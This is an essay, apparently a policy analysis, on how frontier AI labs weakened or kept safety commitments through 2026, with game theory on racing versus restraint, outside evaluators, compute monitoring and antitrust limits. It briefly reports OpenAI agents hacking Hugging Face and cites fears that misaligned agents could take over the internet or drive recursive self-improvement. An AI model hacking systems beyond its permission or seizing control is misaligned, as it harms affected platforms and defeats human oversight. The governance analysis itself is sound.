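Anthropic had promised more than its rivals about what it would do if its safety work fell behind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards for models at higher safety levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

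Anthropic had already loosened some details. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In May it decided that security at its third level of safeguards did not need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and it activated that level the same month. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little to the risk. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it would have had to meet it.

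On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version that no longer contained the general commitment to pause. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", it wrote of the industry-wide measures in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision. In place of the old commitment, it promises:

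- a public roadmap of safety goals, which it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments;
- a report every three to six months on the risks of its models; and
- a review of that report by outside experts, if a model can automate AI research and Anthropic has withheld important information from the public version.

Anthropic mainly cited competition, arguing that if a careful lab paused while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced a situation in which it would have to pause alone.

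Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. The federal government had also done less about AI safety than the company had hoped. One company might also be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

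The new policy does keep some commitments to delay, but they depend on competitors. They cover models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress:

1. If Anthropic is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
2. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.
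3. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when several labs are close together and one of them is careless. That is the situation Anthropic says it worries about, and arguably when the public would most need somebody to slow down. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but this leaves the decision to its managers.

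Critics saw the revision as a broken promise. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders had concluded that labs' safety commitments in general were worthless. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had stated that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. In a comment on the same post, a critic said that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding on more than a dozen occasions.

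Both sides can be right, because a written policy may allow changes that a company's employees have led people not to expect. Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing the change in advance instead of waiting until it had to pause and then refusing. Anthropic says the old policy led it to develop filters that block dangerous questions about biological and chemical weapons, and rivals soon imitated the policy. But the promise to pause would have mattered most when it was hardest to keep, and the company withdrew it before then.

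### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Rivals had already adopted similar exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

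Google DeepMind's clause is broader and does not include the conditions that OpenAI set for itself. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they do little good unless everyone applies them. It added that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

Each clause is defensible on its own, since one lab's safeguard may achieve little if the dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere. The clauses are more worrying together because a single careless release could give several labs grounds to lower their standards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warned that this practice could weaken standards across the industry. The 2026 calls for a coordinated slowdown come from the same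 fear of acting alone.

### The European code and the companies that refused it

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is harder for labs to back out of. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models. Signing is optional, but the AI Act binds every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that each company must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet these duties, while other companies must show it another way.

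Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainty and objected that the code went far beyond what the Act required. He pointed out that dozens of large European companies had also asked for a delay to the rules, and argued that the rules would hold back AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and the copyright provisions overreached. Both companies remained subject to the whole Act.

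Refusing carried little risk for the first year. The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate companies or fine them until 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission can now demand documents, test models and order companies to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, that could be roughly $6 billion.

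The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler inferred from them that the office expects companies to sign the code or comply with its three chapters another way. If so, Meta and xAI have avoided little of the work by not signing. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of models after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. She did not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether Meta and xAI were among them.

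Signing has not protected companies from scrutiny. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more information on how many safety incidents there had recently been and what the companies had changed in response. No fine against Meta, xAI or any other lab under these rules had become public by early December.

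The Commission may also lack the staff to check what labs tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The advocacy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In a November open letter, Pour Demain and other groups complained that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations.

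### Which promises lasted, and what breaking them cost

The leading labs have mostly kept promises that took little effort and were easy to check, such as joining a forum, describing a model's abilities or publishing a framework, though sometimes late. The record is weaker on promises that involve outside scrutiny. Companies were slow to give governments access to their models, and most showed little evidence of how they protect model weights. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is the least reliable. At least three leading labs now make some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do, and no lab is publicly known to have stopped development because it had crossed its own threshold without adequate safeguards.

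The labs have suffered some embarrassment for their lapses but little else. xAI missed its framework deadline in May 2025 and still won its Pentagon agreement two months later. Google received a critical letter. Anthropic's revenue kept growing after it dropped the promise to pause, but it published the new policy on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, and the publicity from the Pentagon dispute makes it hard to tell whether any customers minded.

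State law has started to penalize labs for breaking some of these promises. Under California's SB 53, for example, a large lab can be fined for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and violations of vaguer frameworks will be harder to prove. A lab may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the changes and its reasons. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy might not lead to a fine.

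## What would make a joint commitment hold?

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, it mainly argued that a careful lab could not usefully stop while its competitors carried on. An agreement that slowed all the leading labs at once would answer that argument. Their executives proposed several such agreements during 2026, and in September six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. No law enforces the accord, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

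### From a pause to "pacing"

On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. It said it would expect to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same. According to Fortune (2026), the proposal would require several well-resourced labs near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop "under the same conditions". Anthropic gave few details but pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

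OpenAI published a different view the same week, writing that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must decide the rules, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. It wanted Congress to have CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, evaluate the most capable ones, according to Invezz's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since a government could enforce a pause the labs had helped design, but Anthropic wanted the labs to start work on one themselves.

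In late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

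Meta did not, although its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed. On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg attacked the rival labs, saying their discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* called this the clearest split inside any of the companies. A senior scientist's signature is evidently a poor guide to what the company will do.

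On 12 September Amodei went further, proposing three steps in an essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*:

1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

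Anthropic committed only to the first step. Within hours, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier. Altman also promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

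### The White House accord and Amodei's five principles

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

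President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

In December the companies agreed that each would form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They will set minimum internal standards by 31 January and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A lab could therefore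 meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet started.

Amodei turned to legislation in his essay of 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described his five principles:

1. Labs would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, after a defined process.
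3. Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. For example, a much more capable new model might have to wait before it could help build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei also wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not shield a lab from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This position was more generous to the states than Anthropic's leaked draft bill.

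Acting alone, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models. It has also moved the start of its next training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. Both delays are real but short, and Anthropic chose their length itself.

| Proposal | What the companies promised | Penalty for breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|
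| Anthropic's call for a pause (June) | Nothing definite; Anthropic expected to slow if others verifiably did | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | Nothing; signatories made a request to the US government | None |
| Amodei's three steps (September) | Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access | Bad publicity |
| White House accord (September) | Six companies promised internal controls, auditors and board oversight | Bad publicity |
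| Amodei's five principles (November) | Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait and delayed one training run | Bad publicity |

A lab could make some of these promises enforceable by writing them into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow.

### Why no lab slows down alone

The labs' situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* pointed out. In this game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all cooperated than if none did.

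Suppose several similar labs must each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers below stand for everything a lab cares about, including profit and safety. They are invented, and only their order and the gaps between them matter:

| | The others restrain | The others race |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab restrains** | 8 | 2 |
| **This lab races** | 10 | 4 |

If the other labs hold back, a lab gets a payoff of 10 by racing and 8 by holding back. If the others race, it gets 4 by racing and 2 by holding back. Racing is better by 2 either way, so every lab races and gets 4, although they could all have had 8. No lab holds back alone, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 2. An agreement to hold back together doesn't solve the problem, because each lab could then raise its payoff from 8 to 10 by leaving.

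A penalty can remove the temptation to race. Let p be the probability that inspectors catch a lab that races, and F the penalty it then pays. Racing while the others hold back is worth 10 − pF on average, so restraint holds if 10 − pF is no more than 8, which means pF must be at least 2. A penalty of 5 needs a detection rate of 40%, and a penalty of 20 needs only 10%. If the penalty is less than 2, the lab will race even if inspectors catch every violation.

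Restraint is easier if racing alone is also bad for the racer, for example because its own model might cause a disaster that ruins it. Suppose a lone racer gets 7 instead of 10. A lab that trusts the others to restrain will now restrain too, without being threatened, because it gets 8 if they all do. But a lab that expects the others to race will still race, because it gets 4 by racing with them and only 2 by restraining alone. Economists call this an assurance game, in which the only obstacle to restraint is a lack of trust. With these numbers, a lab should restrain if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the others will too.

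The labs' leaders may disagree about how much a lab would gain or lose by racing. Amodei thinks a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a lab could lose a great deal by racing alone. Zuckerberg's remarks suggest that he sees much less danger, so he would probably see a larger advantage in racing. An agreement should therefore include penalties even if most of the labs sincerely want to slow down. A lab that never planned to leave loses nothing from a penalty, and the penalty reassures it that the others will stay.

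### Commitments that depend on what others do

A conditional commitment protects a lab from being the only one to hold back. It can also discourage labs from leaving if they expect to deal with one another for a long time. In the same game, suppose the labs choose again every quarter, there is an 80% chance that each quarter is followed by another, and everyone races permanently once they discover that one lab has left. A lab that stays gets 8 a quarter, or 40 in total on average. A lab that leaves gets only 26 if the others discover its departure after one quarter. If they take five quarters, it gets slightly more than 40, so it does better by leaving. With these numbers, the agreement can hold without fines if labs discover violations within about a year.

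This reasoning fails if a lab believes that a few months of secret progress would put it permanently ahead. Recursive self-improvement might make such a lead possible, so the threat of retaliation may be least effective when the labs most need restraint.

DuPont's 1974 promise on CFCs shows another weakness, since the company itself judged when the science had met its condition. A lab that promises to slow down when others "verifiably" do has similar freedom until someone settles which labs count, what slowing means and who decides whether it has happened, and the June proposal settled none of these.

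Existing conditional commitments, such as the competitor clause in OpenAI's framework, mostly let labs do less. Altman's reply in September is more encouraging, because he matched a new restriction on the day Anthropic adopted it. But the restriction was a promise, and evaluators' reports from inside OpenAI would be better evidence.

A stronger design would bind nobody until enough parties had joined. The Montreal Protocol on CFCs took effect in 1989 only because at least 11 parties, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. A lab could sign a similar agreement without fear of being the only one bound by it. Suppose the four labs with Pentagon agreements had been offered a pact to reject "all lawful uses" that took effect only once all four had signed. xAI would have had to decide before the deadline whether to join, and Anthropic would have known whether the other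 labs had committed to refusing too.

Thresholds help an agreement begin, but they don't reduce the temptation to leave afterwards. They also give reluctant companies bargaining power. If every major lab must sign, Meta can demand weaker terms or block the agreement. If the threshold is lower, Meta can stay out and benefit from its rivals' restraint.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators would increase the chance of detecting a violation. Someone working inside a lab can notice that a training run has started early or that managers have overruled a safety team. An auditor who visits once a year might miss this because they see what the lab has prepared. Amodei suggests METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and investigated the Hugging Face incident, as one possible evaluator. He compares the arrangement to that of government supervisors who sometimes work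 inside the largest banks.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors have influence because banks must by law admit them and can face heavy penalties. He also doubts that evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, he writes, so an evaluator who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. If the lab's funders paid evaluators as much as its staff, the evaluators would depend on the same money. Karpf compares the result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

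The pay problem has partial solutions. A fee on all the labs could fund evaluators through a common pool, and barring evaluators from joining a lab for a year or two after they inspect it would make them less eager to please it. Evaluators' lack of power is harder to solve without a law, because a lab that invites them in can restrict what they see or end the arrangement when they become inconvenient.

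Legal powers don't guarantee action either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. The supervisors had found many of the bank's problems but did not force it to fix them in time. In the game, this is a high p with a low F.

The labs' earlier behaviour gives more reason for caution, since companies were slow to give governments the access they had promised in 2023. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators without waiting for rivals is a better sign, and Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with them. A useful test will be whether the evaluators can publish criticism the company dislikes and still keep their access.

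### Monitoring computing power

Outsiders can also track the chips a lab uses. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre for months, which is hard to hide. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would occupy 30,000 chips for about three months if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. Monitors could compare a lab's reports with its chip purchases, its electricity use and the records of the cloud companies that rent it computers.

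This method would work best for an agreement that limited the size of training runs, and less well for the limits Amodei proposes on using AI to improve AI. A chip running an AI researcher looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, so electricity records could not show whether Anthropic had kept to its 14-day wait. Someone would have to inspect the software or the logs. A fixed computing limit also weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

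Companies' support for monitoring has depended on whom it would affect. Anthropic opposed SB 1047's checks on cloud customers in 2024, but two years later it supported location tracking for exported chips, which would mostly affect Nvidia and Chinese buyers. There are good reasons to treat the two differently, but a pacing agreement would require monitoring Anthropic's own data centres.

### Law as a backstop

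Amodei does not think the labs can make a joint commitment hold by themselves. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection could endanger the public. Even if each of the accord's six signatories had a 90% chance of keeping it, independently of the others, there would be only a 53% chance that all six would keep it.

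Unlike a private agreement, a law still applies to a company that walks away. When Twitter left the European disinformation code, the Digital Services Act continued to apply to it, though the Commission took two and a half years to fine the company.

The penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the gain from racing. If each point in the game is worth $1 billion, a lab gains $2 billion by racing. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would be 2,000 times too small. The European AI Act's maximum fine, about $6 billion for Meta, would be enough if regulators caught one violation in three. The pending FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day would take 200 days to reach $2 billion, though executives might worry more about its prison terms. The $2 billion is a guess, but the likely gain from leading the AI industry is far more than a state fine.

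None of these measures limits how fast labs may advance, so a law limiting the whole industry's pace would be new. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that Trump's administration would veto their rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so such a law would need many Republican votes.

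### Labs outside the agreement

Even an agreement among all the American labs would leave out their Chinese competitors. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Amodei accepts part of this argument. In his September essay he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, because beyond that point Chinese projects would overtake them.

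If American labs were eight months ahead of Chinese labs, they could delay their models by eight months in total without falling behind, whether that meant delaying one model by eight months or four models by two months each. They could not keep up a slower pace indefinitely unless Chinese labs slowed down too. Amodei would preserve the lead with export controls on chips, limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, and better protection against theft and distillation. If Chinese labs learn a lot from American models, slower American progress would also slow them somewhat, so a delay may reduce the lead by less than this calculation implies.

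The Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders in another way. Its members stopped buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, which gave those countries a reason to join. Access to advanced chips could be a similar incentive for Chinese labs to accept inspections. But the United States would have to offer to relax its chip controls, and Amodei wants to keep them while also seeking cooperation. The Chinese government may see an offer to slow down together under those controls as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

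The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Anthropic mentioned, shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. For 13 years American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. But counting missiles is much easier than checking what software a data centre is running. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. The United States and China have so far made a smaller start on AI. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents.

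Some Western companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the September accord either, although both develop models and rent computers to other developers. Open-weight models are another difficulty, because people who download one can keep improving it whatever its developer has promised.

### What antitrust law allows

Amodei called some of the most useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Labs that agreed to delay their next models would be jointly holding back a product, much as a cartel does when it limits supply. A good motive may not make the agreement legal. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that the society should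 take that argument to Congress.

A government could use this law against a joint commitment, as the case of four carmakers shows. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to make their new cars about 3.7% cleaner each year, while the Trump administration was planning to freeze the national standard. This was a stricter-side break, since General Motors, Toyota and others did not join and later supported the administration in court. Trump attacked the deal on Twitter on 21 August. The next day the leaders of the Justice Department's antitrust division told staff to open an investigation, according to congressional testimony by John Elias, a lawyer in the division. The department examined whether the four had illegally agreed with one another and closed the case in February 2020 without taking action.

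The carmakers had a good defence because they had negotiated with a state regulator, and antitrust law broadly protects companies that petition a government or follow its rules. In August 2020 they and Volvo signed separate, binding agreements with California. Labs that promised only one another to slow down would have less protection. The carmakers still faced months of legal bills and uncertainty during the inquiry, so an administration can make a joint commitment more burdensome without winning in court.

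Regulators have reason to be suspicious of joint commitments. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI labs could similarly use a "common safety standard" to agree on how little safety work each will do.

Labs that want to coordinate could reduce the legal risk by making separate promises to a government, as the carmakers eventually did. Congress could also write an exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve some voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, though the government would have to supervise the agreements. Trump's support for the White House accord makes a federal case against its signatories unlikely while he is in office,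 but his signature doesn't exempt them from antitrust law.

If labs jointly refused the Pentagon's terms, as imagined above, they would run a legal risk. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC who had together refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. Labs that refused to assist with surveillance wouldn't be asking for more money, so a court might treat them more leniently, but their lawyers would probably still advise each company to decide alone.

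### Who gains from a slower pace, and who should set it?

Some critics think pacing is a way for the leading labs to protect their position. Sacks warned that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down voluntarily, people would know their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares and, in Karpf's view, winning the race.

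Whether they are right depends on the rule. Requirements with a high fixed cost, such as a permanent team of evaluators, burden a small lab more than Anthropic. A limit on how quickly the most advanced models may improve would instead hold back the leaders while others caught up. Anthropic has already adopted the practice of having permanent evaluators, so it would lose little if the law required it of everyone. Its support for a strict limit on the pace of improvement would be better evidence that it was willing to give something up.

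Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a simpler objection when the July statement came out: "It is their company. They could just stop." The game explains why a lab might sincerely want a general slowdown and still refuse to stop alone. That is not a reason to refuse delays the lab can bear, and Anthropic's decision to wait until January shows that at least one lab can bear some.

The objection that companies should not set the pace at all is harder to answer. A slower pace may delay treatments for people who are ill now. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A faster pace exposes people to risks they did not accept. The labs' executives have a large financial interest in the choice and no mandate to make it for everyone else. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation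 and a change in the competition between labs can reduce the danger.

OpenAI's June position that governments must decide is therefore right in principle, but Trump told the companies to police themselves when they signed the accord. If they wait for the federal government to set the pace, competition will continue to set it. Temporary commitments that end when a law replaces them would avoid some of this problem, provided the companies do not also write the law.
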